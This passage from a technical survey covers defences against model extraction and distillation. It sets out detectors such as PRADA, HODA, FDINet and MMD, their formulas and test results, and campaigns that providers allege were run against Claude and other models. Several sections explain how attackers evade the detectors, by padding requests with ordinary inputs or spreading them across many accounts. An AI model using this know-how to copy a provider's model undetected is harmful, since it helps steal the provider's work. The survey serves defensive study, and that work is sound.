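This nearly reverses the boundary scores, which rate a typical example as harmless. Chen and colleagues justify it with an experiment on handwritten digits, in which models trained on the most central quarter of the examples were clearly more accurate than those trained on the outermost quarter. The two views may apply to different stages of an attack. An attacker starting a copy from scratch needs typical examples to teach it what each class looks like, while an attacker with a fairly good copy gains more from borderline examples. If so, a provider that uses only one of the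 scores is poorly protected during the other stage.

The running total for a class is

total = (r² / d̄²) · Σ s(x)².

In effect, each query covers a circle of radius at most r, and the total is the share of the class's central region that these circles cover. The total includes only queries that are within d̄ of the centre and not within r of an earlier query. If d̄ were 20 times r, a query at the centre would add 0.0021 and one at the edge of the region 0.0006. An account would then reach the paper's limit of 0.2 after between 95 and 320 counted queries in that class.

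Once an account passes the limit, QUEEN returns answers meant to make the copy worse. Let p be the target's true probabilities and q the copy's present ones. Training on p moves the copy in the direction p − q. The provider instead returns 2q − p, which moves the copy in the opposite direction, because (2q − p) − q = −(p − q). The provider cannot see q, so it estimates q with small models trained on parts of its own data. If the target gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the small models give 0.6 and 0.4, the customer receives 0.3 and 0.7. The top label changes from "cat" to "dog", so a legitimate user who passes the limit can receive a wrong label.

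For queries outside the central region, QUEEN alters the probabilities but keeps the label, starting with the first query and regardless of the account's total. The region's radius is the average distance of the training examples, so many of those examples would lie outside it. Customers with normal images will therefore often get distorted probabilities.

Chen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50,000 images from another collection. An attacker who trained directly on the returned probabilities got a copy that was 87% accurate without a defence and 10% accurate against QUEEN. But an attacker who kept only the labels reached 81% against QUEEN, and one who first estimated the original probabilities from the altered ones reached 84%. Since attackers can choose their method, the accuracy of the best copy is a fairer measure of the defence. The table gives this accuracy for four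 image collections, both for QUEEN and for a provider that returns only hard labels.

| Image collection | Best copy, no defence | Best copy, hard labels only | Best copy, QUEEN | Target accuracy lost with QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 85.2% | 84.2% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 1.9 points |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 80.8% | 76.5% | 70.2% | 1.7 points |
| Caltech-256 | 83.6% | 76.0% | 72.4% | 3.7 points |

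QUEEN lowers the accuracy of the best copy by one to six points more than hard labels do. Hard labels withhold the probabilities from customers but don't change the target's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, QUEEN reduces users' accuracy by at least as much as this extra reduction in the copy's accuracy. In the experiments, both users' accuracy and the copy's recover when the limit is raised, although a summary sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for the copy.

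### Calibrated proof of work

A provider can also leave its answers unchanged and make suspicious accounts spend more computing time to get them. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) require each customer to solve a puzzle before reading the model's predictions. The puzzle gets harder the more an account's answers reveal beyond what a normal customer's would.

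They measure what an answer reveals with PATE, a technique from differential privacy. Like the *DiMEx* score, it compares the predictions of models trained on different parts of the training data, here called teachers. The paper uses 250 of them for handwritten digits. When a query arrives, the teachers vote on its class. A near-unanimous vote means that the answer hardly depends on any one part of the data, so the privacy cost is low. A split vote makes it high. The calculation starts from the probability that random noise added to the votes would change the winner:

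½ · Σ erfc((n* − n_i) / (2σ)), summed over the losing classes i,

where n* is the winner's vote count, n_i is the count for class i, and σ is the size of the noise, here 10. If the vote is 240 to 10, this probability is practically zero. At 130 to 120 it is 24%. The provider uses the noise only for this calculation and returns the target's real answer.

The provider adds up the privacy cost of each account's queries and compares it with the total it expects from a legitimate user after the same number of queries. The difference x sets how long the puzzle should take, through a function such as a^x. With the paper's value of a = 1.0075, the time doubles for every 93 units of difference. The puzzle is HashCash, which is also used in bitcoin mining. The customer has to find a string of characters to add to the provider's text so that a scrambling function turns the combined text into a result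 starting with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, but the provider can check the solution with one. Because x is an absolute difference, a customer whose queries are unusually easy for the model also gets harder puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting an upper and a lower bound where legitimate users differ a lot.

On the digit classifier, the defence had very different effects depending on the images sent:

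| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, with digits | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Attacker with ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 2,000,000 | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 95.2% |
| Attacker with digits | 8,000 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |

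Ordinary users waited 14% longer here, and 3% to 23% longer across the three image collections in the main comparison. The attacker with photographs waited 289 times as long, or just under six hours. A similar attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier took about a day and produced a copy with 88% accuracy. These delays would not deter anyone who badly wanted the model, and an attacker can shorten them with faster hardware.

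The defence barely slowed the attacker who had digits, adding only eight seconds. This attacker trained on the 8,000 answers together with 8,000 unlabelled digits and got the best copy in the table. The "ordinary user" in these tests is a simulation that also sends randomly chosen digits, so any score based on queries would rate the two accounts similarly. A model trained on that user's answers would also be a good copy.

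Dziedzic and colleagues reject a plain count of queries because the ordinary user and the attacker with photographs sent the same number and could train about equally accurate models. The privacy cost separates the two, at 2,576 for the user and 5,301 for the attacker. In a companion test, adding up the entropies of the target's answers separated them far more widely, at 38 and 4,367, with almost no extra computation. Calculating the privacy cost roughly doubled the time to answer a batch of digit queries and made it nearly nine times as long for photographs of house numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues still consider the privacy cost more secure, because nobody can compute it without the training data.

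Neither total measures how good a copy the attacker can train. The attacker with digits had the most accurate copy and the lowest privacy cost of the four, at 2,047. The attacker with photographs had a high privacy cost because a digit classifier's teachers disagree about pictures of dogs and cars, which few customers of such a service would send.

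## Scoring queries by how unlike ordinary traffic they look

Several detectors flag possible extraction by measuring how far a query, or an account's series of queries, departs from ordinary traffic. They look for queries that ordinary customers would have no reason to send. An out-of-distribution query is unlike the target model's training data or unlike what the model's users normally send.

How unusual a query looks does not determine how much an attacker learns from it. Suppose almost all customers of the classifier with the secret threshold at 0.3 send values between 0.2 and 0.5. An attacker already knows that the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. If they query 0.99, a detector of unusual queries would flag it, but they learn nothing because the answer is certain to be "yes". If they then query 0.28, which looks like ordinary traffic, they gain almost a full bit.

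The same mismatch appears with real images. In *FDINet*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a version of Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor that trains its own copy on each account's answers and checks how often that copy agrees with the target. The monitor gave high readings to legitimate accounts, because its copy learned a lot from ordinary images, and very low readings to two attacks that sent computer-generated images. Yao and colleagues treat this as a fault in the monitor, but it is also evidence that the most unusual queries can be among the least informative. Such queries can still do damage in bulk. One of the two attacks produced copies whose top three guesses included the right class for 83% to 97% of test images.

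Unusual queries can still point to an attack, because an attacker who lacks data like the target's has to send something else, such as altered images, generated images or photographs collected for another purpose. These detectors therefore respond to where an attacker's queries come from, and they work only as long as attackers have no good supply of ordinary inputs.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

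Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to look at how an account's queries relate to one another, so it needs no description of what ordinary images look like. When a query x arrives and the target assigns it to class c, PRADA computes

d_min(x) = min ‖x − y‖ over all y in G_c,

where G_c is the set of queries it has stored for that account and class. For images, the distance is the straight-line distance between the pixel values. PRADA adds d_min to a list D, which covers all the account's classes together. To save memory, it stores the query itself only if d_min exceeds a threshold T_c, equal to the mean of the distances recorded for the stored queries minus their standard deviation. The first query in a class has nothing to be compared with, so it goes into the store without adding to D.

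The distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expect the distances between an ordinary customer's queries to roughly follow one too. An attacker who makes new queries by altering old ones in steps of a fixed size produces many nearly equal distances, which show up as spikes in the distribution.

Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality to the rest:

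W = (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n d_n)² / Σ (d_i − d̄)².

Here d₁ to d_n are the distances in ascending order, d̄ is their mean, and the a's are constants that depend only on n. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they don't. PRADA repeats the test with every new query and raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

Ten distances are too few for PRADA but enough to show the arithmetic. The sum in the numerator is 0.574 × (largest − smallest) + 0.329 × (second largest − second smallest), plus the next three gaps inwards multiplied by 0.214, 0.122 and 0.040 respectively. For the customer in the first row below, the sum is 7.67, its square is 58.8 and the denominator is 60, so W is 0.98.

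| Account | Distances | W |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with varied images | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 0.98 |
| Attacker who alters earlier images in fixed steps | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 10, 11 | 0.64 |
| Car photographing road signs as it approaches them | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 12, 14 | 0.64 |

At δ = 0.95, PRADA would flag the car as well as the attacker. The car's successive pictures of one sign are nearly identical, but its first picture of the next sign differs sharply from them.

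Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and one of German road signs. On the digits, with δ = 0.95, it took 120 and 140 queries to detect two attacks that alter earlier images, and it raised no false alarms. Both attacks start with 100 natural digits, so PRADA needed at most 40 altered images to detect either one. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which sends 5,000 random queries before searching for the decision boundary. Juuti and colleagues don't consider this a problem, since that attack copies neural networks very poorly.

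The road-sign classifier was harder to protect. At δ = 0.87 there were no false alarms, but PRADA missed one of the four attacks because that attack's large steps happened to produce natural-looking distances between queries. Raising δ to 0.94 caught it after 440 queries, but PRADA then raised many false alarms on a simulated self-driving car, which sent 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each sequence taken while approaching a single sign. Juuti and colleagues left the car out when they calculated the 0.1% false-alarm rate for this setting, and they concede that PRADA may not suit every service.

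At the intermediate setting of 0.90, PRADA flagged 0.6% of 50-query windows on average. A simulated customer sent 6,000 queries, or 120 windows, and would have a 51% chance of triggering at least one alarm if alarms were independent. Alarms probably clustered in certain kinds of account, so the chance would be lower for some customers and higher for others.

An attacker can also copy much of a model's behavior before PRADA raises even an early alarm. In the stronger of the two attacks on the digit classifier, a copy trained on only the 100 natural digits agreed with the target on 83% of test images, and another 102,300 queries raised this to 98%. PRADA stopped the attack after a small fraction of these queries, but the attacker had already reached 83% using ordinary images, which PRADA isn't designed to flag.

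In later tests, PRADA worked mainly against attackers who alter images. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021), in *HODA*, tested it on accounts that each sent 500 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It flagged 94% to 97% of the accounts that altered images, but under 5% of those that sent natural photographs from another collection. Two of the groups that reran PRADA report very different false alarm rates. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report false alarms for 0.05% of accounts on CIFAR-10 with δ at 0.973, whereas Yao and colleagues report them for 36% of 500-query batches with δ at 0.97. A lower δ should give fewer alarms, so the difference must come from how each group set up its test.

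### SEAT and near-duplicate queries

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for altered images more directly, by searching an account's queries for nearly identical pairs. Pixel distances are a crude guide to similarity, so SEAT first passes each image through an encoder. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a similarity encoder prepared by adversarial training, or training on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. The aim is for an image and its altered version to have similar encoder outputs. An attacker who makes thousands of variations on a few hundred images leaves many close pairs. Customers and attackers who send varied photographs both leave few, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues call SEAT ineffective against such attackers.

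Yao and colleagues' rerun mostly supports them. With 500 queries per batch, SEAT flagged 69% to 91% of batches from attacks that alter images. Against two attacks that choose natural photographs, it flagged 45% to 65% on three of the four target models and none on the fourth, which classifies faces. With 50 queries per batch, it never flagged more than 43% of any attack's batches. The original SEAT may do better, because Yao and colleagues were comparing it with their own detector and used the target model, after a little extra training, as its encoder.

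The car that photographs road signs would presumably trouble SEAT as well, since its near-identical pictures are what the detector counts.

### Comparing queries with the training data

The detectors that followed compare an account's queries with the target's own training data, which lets them catch natural photographs of the wrong kind.

HODA, a detector by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, records how hard each query is for the target model. The provider saves several versions of the model during training and runs every query through all of them. A query's hardness is the position, counting from zero, of the first version whose answer matches those of all the later ones. If five saved versions classify an image as deer, horse, dog, dog and dog, its hardness is 2. Easy images, which every version classifies the same way, have a hardness of 0.

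HODA turns each account's hardness scores into a histogram and compares it with a reference histogram from held-out images, meaning images that the provider kept out of training. The distance between them is

1 − Cov(account, reference) / (σ_account · σ_reference),

that is, one minus the correlation between the two sets of bar heights. To set the alarm threshold, the provider draws 40,000 random sequences of held-out images and takes the largest distance that any of them produces. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 simulated customers and 10,000 simulated attackers for each of four attacks. With 11 saved versions and 100 queries per account, it flagged every attacker against the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.02% of the customers. It stores only 11 whole numbers per account, but the provider has to run 11 models on each query.

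Hardness is closely related to the boundary scores. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues plotted the test images and found most of the hard ones at the edges of the class clusters. One CIFAR-10 target model misclassified almost half of the hardest images. A customer who consults the model mainly about difficult cases would therefore send too few easy queries and could look like an attacker, much as with a margin-based filter.

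FDINet, the detector that Yao and colleagues built, uses the target's internal features. For each class, the provider selects 20 or 100 training images that the target classifies with high confidence. When a query arrives, FDINet measures

‖F_l(x) − F_l(x_j)‖

for each selected image x_j in the predicted class and for each of five layers l, where F_l is the output of that layer. With 100 selected images, this gives 500 distances per query. A small neural network, trained on the target's training data and on an outside collection, uses these distances to label the query normal or suspicious. FDINet raises the alarm when the share of suspicious queries in a batch passes a threshold.

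At 50 queries per batch, the detector flagged 80% to 100% of attack batches across six attacks and four image classifiers, and at most 4.1% of legitimate batches. At 500 queries, it again flagged 80% to 100% of attack batches, and no legitimate ones. These low false-positive rates depend heavily on batching. Up to about 35% of a legitimate account's queries looked suspicious for general photographs, and up to 44% for road signs, so a provider that refused individual queries based on this score would turn away much ordinary traffic.

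The choice of outside collection also helped FDINet. For three of the four classifiers, the collection came from the same source as the photographs used in two of the attacks, although the individual images were different. A real provider would not know which collection an attacker would use. For the face classifier, the detector trained on one collection of faces and the attackers used another, and FDINet still caught 84% and 97% of those two attacks' batches at 50 queries.

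*SAME* (2023) needs no outside data. The provider trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on the target's training images with parts of each image hidden. The network learns to fill in the gaps in familiar images and should do worse with unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error marks a query as suspicious. An auxiliary model corrects the target's prediction for the rebuilt image, and a second error term measures how far the predictions deviate. The final score combines the two errors. *SAME* keeps no history of an account's queries and needs no access to the target's internals, so it is easier to add to an existing service than the other detectors. However, unlike FDINet, which uses batches of queries, it cannot average out a customer's occasional odd image.

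### The account-aware detector

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, make that point about customers' odd images and score each query together with the account's most recent ones. Their detector keeps the features of the last N queries, as computed by the target's own encoder, and sorts them by predicted class. For each class c it compares the mean m_c and covariance matrix S_c of the account's features with the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of the training data:

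d_c = ‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr( Σ_c + S_c − 2(Σ_c S_c)^½ ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class:

score = Σ (n_c / N) · d_c.

With a single feature, d_c is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the training images of cats have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an account's queries labeled as cats have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The distance is 4 + 1 = 5. If 48 of the last 64 queries were labeled as cats and the other 16 were labeled as dogs and matched the training data exactly, the score would be 0.75 × 5 = 3.75.

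Mei and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of legitimate queries are wrongly flagged, and report the share of attack queries that pass. When legitimate users sent held-out images from the target model's own dataset, no attack queries passed for four of the five classifiers, with windows of 8 to 32 queries. For the fifth, which sorts images into 100 classes, 11% passed even with a window of 256.

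Mei and colleagues then replaced the held-out images with similar ones from elsewhere. For the digit classifier, they used digits from the US Postal Service, and the detector missed 8% of attack queries with a window of 16. It missed 12.5% when the simulated customers sent only seven of the ten digits, and 14.5% when they sent only three. Customers who sent a narrower range of digits were therefore harder to tell from attackers, whereas a score based on coverage separates such customers most easily. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector missed between 1% and 2% of attack queries after the same kind of change. The researchers expect larger windows to reduce the misses, but a larger window is slower to register a change in what an account sends.

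### What counted as legitimate traffic

The table compares the five detectors that pool an account's queries. The false-alarm rates in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. All the tests used image classifiers.

| Detector | What it reads | Queries needed | Stand-in for legitimate traffic | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Smallest distance to the account's earlier queries in the same class | Over 100; alarms came after 120 to 5,560 | Held-out digits and road signs, similar images from other collections, random noise, driving sequences | 0% to 0.6% of 50-query windows, leaving out driving sequences at one setting |
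| SEAT, as rerun by Yao and colleagues | Near-duplicate pairs | 500 | Held-out images | 0% to 4% of batches |
| HODA | Histogram of how hard the queries are | 100 | Held-out images; similar images from another collection | 0.02% of accounts; 5.27% with the other collection |
| FDINet | Distances to typical training images in the target's internal features | 50 or 500 | Held-out images | Up to 4.1% of batches at 50 queries; 0% at 500 |
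| Detector by Mei and colleagues | Mean and spread of the account's features in each class | 8 to 256 | Held-out images; similar images from other collections | Set at 5% of queries; the detector then missed 0% to 11% of attack queries, or 1% to 14.5% with the other collections |

None of the tests in the table used queries from real customers. "Legitimate traffic" usually meant held-out images from the dataset used to train the target model. These match the training data about as closely as any images can, so they are easy to tell apart from an attacker's. Real customers use different cameras, send blurred or badly cropped pictures, submit the same file twice, and try out a service with whatever is on their phones.

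Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 accounts that sent pictures from STL-10, which has nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes but comes from another source. HODA flagged 5.27% of these accounts (the figure in its table row), over 250 times the share flagged with held-out images. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 brought the share of STL-10 accounts flagged down to almost zero and hardly reduced detection. A provider can make that correction only if it has images like those its customers send. Setting the threshold at the largest distance among held-out images would not have revealed the need for a higher one.

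The researchers also sent the STL-10 images, which had counted as legitimate queries to the first classifier, to a second classifier they had trained on 100 other classes. HODA flagged every account. The paper counts these accounts as attackers caught because it assumes that only attackers send out-of-distribution queries. A customer who misunderstood what the second service was for would have looked identical, and under this assumption no test could count flagging that customer as a false alarm.

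### Attackers with ordinary data

*MISLEADER* (2025) makes the main objection to such detectors, which is that they rely on attack queries being out-of-distribution, and proposes a defence that does not. The detectors cannot identify an attacker who can get ordinary inputs, like the one who sent digits in Dziedzic and colleagues' test. The objection is stronger for more general target models, because if a model was trained on pictures of almost everything, few pictures are unlike its training data.

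Mei and colleagues call it their "fundamental assumption" that legitimate queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do, and say that detection would be unsolvable without it. They argue that attackers have little data like the training data, and that anyone who had enough would not need to steal the model. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also assume that attackers in most real settings have little or no such data.

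This reply is convincing if the attacker would need labelled data. But unlabelled data is often plentiful where labels are expensive, which is the situation active learning was designed for. A company might have 100,000 photographs of skin lesions but no diagnoses, and it could get the diagnoses by paying to query a diagnostic model. The reply also does not cover attackers who want to fool the target model, since they need that model's own answers and not just correct labels.

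Several of the tests gave attackers some in-distribution data. The image-altering attacks against PRADA began with ten natural images per class, and PRADA raised no alarm until the attackers began sending altered ones. In two of the attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier protected by FDINet, the attackers' photographs partly overlapped with CIFAR-10. FDINet flagged 80% and 82% of the 50-query batches in those attacks, compared with 98% and 100% in attacks that used generated images.

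Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave attackers 1,000 normal images to mix with their other queries, which the attackers reused when they ran out. As the share of normal queries rose, HODA needed more queries per account, up to 4,000, but it still caught most of the attacks. It did not catch them reliably when 90% of the queries were normal and the rest were natural photographs sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker who pads queries this heavily has to send ten times as many.

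Mei and colleagues also tested attackers who mix in ordinary images against a defence that returns random labels to accounts that score as malicious. For CIFAR-10, the attacker had 5,000 ordinary (in-distribution) images and sent nine outside photographs with each one. The resulting copy was 89% accurate without the defence and 26% with it. A copy trained only on the answers to the 5,000 ordinary images was 71% accurate. Mei and colleagues count this as a success because adding the outside photographs gives the attacker a worse copy. But an attacker who noticed this could send only the ordinary images, which contain nothing unusual for the detector to flag, and get a copy that is 71% accurate.

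## Scoring requests to large language models

Most of the scores described so far assume that the target model picks one class from a fixed list. A large language model instead generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and no single decision boundary separates them.

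A provider could still compute a margin or an entropy at each step, but these numbers often reflect only the choice of wording. If a model opens its replies with "Hello" 41% of the time and "Hi" 40% of the time, the margin is 0.01, yet an attacker gains nothing from learning which word came up. A line of code that the model writes with near certainty has a margin close to 1, but it may still be useful to an attacker whose weaker model gets that line wrong.

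### Informative as valuable for training

Someone who distils a language model wants training data. A natural measure of a request x and its answer y is therefore how much they improve the copy:

value(x, y) = (copy's error before training on x and y) − (copy's error afterwards),

where the error is an average over the tasks that the attacker wants the copy to perform. This is close to the prediction-based measure of informativeness described earlier, with the attacker's tasks as the chosen inputs. The answer to "What is 17 × 3?" has almost no value for a copy that can already multiply. A worked solution to a problem the copy cannot solve may have a lot, especially if the same method works on other problems.

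The provider doesn't have the copy, so it has to look for outward signs of this value. A user may request a kind of output that trains other models well, or a stretch of traffic may look more like data set collection than ordinary use.

### Reasoning traces

Providers guard the reasoning trace most closely. This is the text, also called the chain of thought, that many models write before their final answer. OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, that traces can contain information the final answer leaves out. For example, the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model little about how to reach it. The trace may run to thousands of tokens, and a student model trained on it is trained to predict each one, including those where the teacher model corrects a mistake.

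Anthropic calls transcripts of its Claude models' reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists distillation from such reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of the attack. Providers now usually hide the traces and show customers a summary. Google's Gemini once displayed them, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably stopped because it feared distillation.

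OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from a teacher model's exact reasoning traces. It trained copies of the same pretrained student on the teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One copy learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer normally sees. Another had the exact traces. After a first round of fine-tuning, in which a student learns to imitate the examples, the copy with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests.

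The student with exact traces lost most of its advantage after a second round of training, which used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested. With less computation, the student trained on visible output did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, as an advantage that persisted at higher levels of computation.

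OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result supports that conclusion for attackers who only fine-tune and for those who can run the copy at great length on each problem. An attacker who can do reinforcement learning but uses only modest compute per problem when running the copy seems to lose little by working from visible output. This was a single internal study in one field, and the results could differ in others, such as mathematics.

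### The campaigns that providers report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases through other firms' observations. The same month, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

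OpenAI said in November that it had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer. On 24 and 25 July, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched a pattern for extracting reasoning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI later connected more than 15,000 users to related activity. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the users belonged to one operation.

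These attributions are the companies' allegations against competitors. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI described the July requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful". The Chinese government has rejected the wider claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

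If the figures are roughly right, they pose a problem for scores that treat each account separately. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 700 exchanges per account. In OpenAI's July campaign, users averaged about four requests each over the two days, far fewer than the 50 to 500 that most of the image detectors needed. This is why providers also look for patterns across accounts.

Coverage scores, which penalise accounts whose queries range widely, may also flag the wrong accounts. The extraction traffic Anthropic describes is instead concentrated in a few areas, with huge volumes, highly repetitive structures, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. In its example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its conclusions fully. One such prompt looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands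 of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The requests were also for work that ordinary customers pay for. Anthropic lists coding, tool use, data analysis and grading answers against a set of criteria. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues in discussing trade secrets that even mass distillation mostly produces output of a kind that any legitimate user could get.

### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary traffic

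Even when each request looks ordinary on its own, a provider can test whether a large batch of requests looks ordinary as a whole. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) do this by comparing two samples of text. The first is a set of past requests that the provider believes to be legitimate. The second is a window of incoming traffic from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

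A sentence encoder first turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of embeddings. For a legitimate sample X with m requests and a window Y with n, the squared discrepancy is

MMD²(X, Y) = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(x_i, y_j).

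The first two sums run over all pairs of different requests within a sample, and the third over all pairs with one request from each. The function k measures similarity:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

The similarity between two requests equals 1 when their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the embeddings move apart, at a rate set by σ. Liu and colleagues choose a base value of σ from the typical distance between legitimate requests, then average the results for half, one, two and four times that value.

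The formula adds the average similarities within the two samples and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between pairs of legitimate requests, 0.80 between pairs of requests in the window, and 0.55 between a legitimate request and one from the window. The squared discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.30. If the window were another sample of legitimate traffic, all three averages would be about 0.60 and the result would be close to zero.

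The provider can set the threshold from legitimate traffic alone. It draws 1,000 pairs of samples from this traffic, computes the discrepancy for each pair, and takes the value that 95% of them fall below. The score of an incoming window is its average discrepancy from 20 legitimate samples. The measured false alarm rate on legitimate windows was 0.3%, although 5% of the legitimate pairs exceed the threshold. The averaging probably explains the difference, because a mean of 20 comparisons varies less than a single comparison.

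Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack traffic with legitimate traffic. The attack requests came from four published attacks, which used medical questions, prompts in the style of a reading test, and text derived from Wikipedia. The legitimate requests came mostly from data sets for the target's own task, such as film reviews or news items. For the medical attack, they were health-related requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each window held 1,500 requests.

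They adapted six other methods to the same embeddings and the same kind of window. PRADA, which detects unusual distances, and SEAT, which detects near-duplicates, were described earlier. CAP comes from a defence that alters answers, and its score measures coverage. DATE detects anomalous text. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the average of legitimate ones, allowing for the spread in each direction, and pseudo-class energy adapts a general score for unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the share of windows flagged at each proportion of attack traffic.

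| Method | No attack (false alarms) | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
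| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD raised far fewer false alarms than any other method and had the highest detection rate per window at every attack share except 5%. Mahalanobis distance detected more windows at that share, but it also flagged one legitimate window in seven. In a separate test on five of the pairings, Liu and colleagues lowered MMD's threshold until it flagged 1.6% of legitimate windows, and it then detected 83.6% of windows with 5% attack traffic. MMD's weaker result at 5% in the table may therefore be due more to a strict threshold than to the method.

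The adapted versions of the older detectors also make them look better than they are. When Liu and colleagues kept PRADA closer to its original form, it raised alarms on 51.6% of legitimate users' streams and 49.0% of attackers', which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of legitimate users and 15.0% of attackers. Used on individual requests, DATE ranked a random attack request above a random legitimate one 49.5% of the time, which is also about chance. The attack requests weren't unusual, so methods that look for unusual inputs had little to detect.

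### Diluted and contaminated traffic

MMD has difficulty detecting small amounts of attack traffic because, if a fraction ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the expected squared discrepancy is only ρ² times its value for a window of attack traffic alone. In the example above, a window with 5% attack traffic would score 0.05² × 0.30 = 0.00075, or 1/400 of the score for attack traffic alone.

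Larger windows improve detection because the random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of requests. On five of the pairings, MMD caught 1.2% of windows with 5% attack traffic when the windows held 100 requests, and 74.4% when they held 1,500. Windows that consisted entirely of attack requests were easy to catch at every size. The provider can therefore use fairly small windows for an account used only for distillation, but needs large ones when it pools requests from many customers. A flag on a pooled window is hard to act on because the score does not identify which requests came from the attacker. At a 5% attack share, only 75 of the 1,500 requests would be the attacker's.

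The choice of sentence encoder also affects this hardest case. Across five encoders, the detection rate at 5% attack traffic ranged from 52% to 72%, while false alarms stayed between 0.3% and 1.7% of windows.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the provider has a clean sample of legitimate traffic. Liu and colleagues mixed attack requests into that sample and set the threshold again:

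| Attack share of the "legitimate" sample | Clean windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack flagged | Windows with 10% attack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
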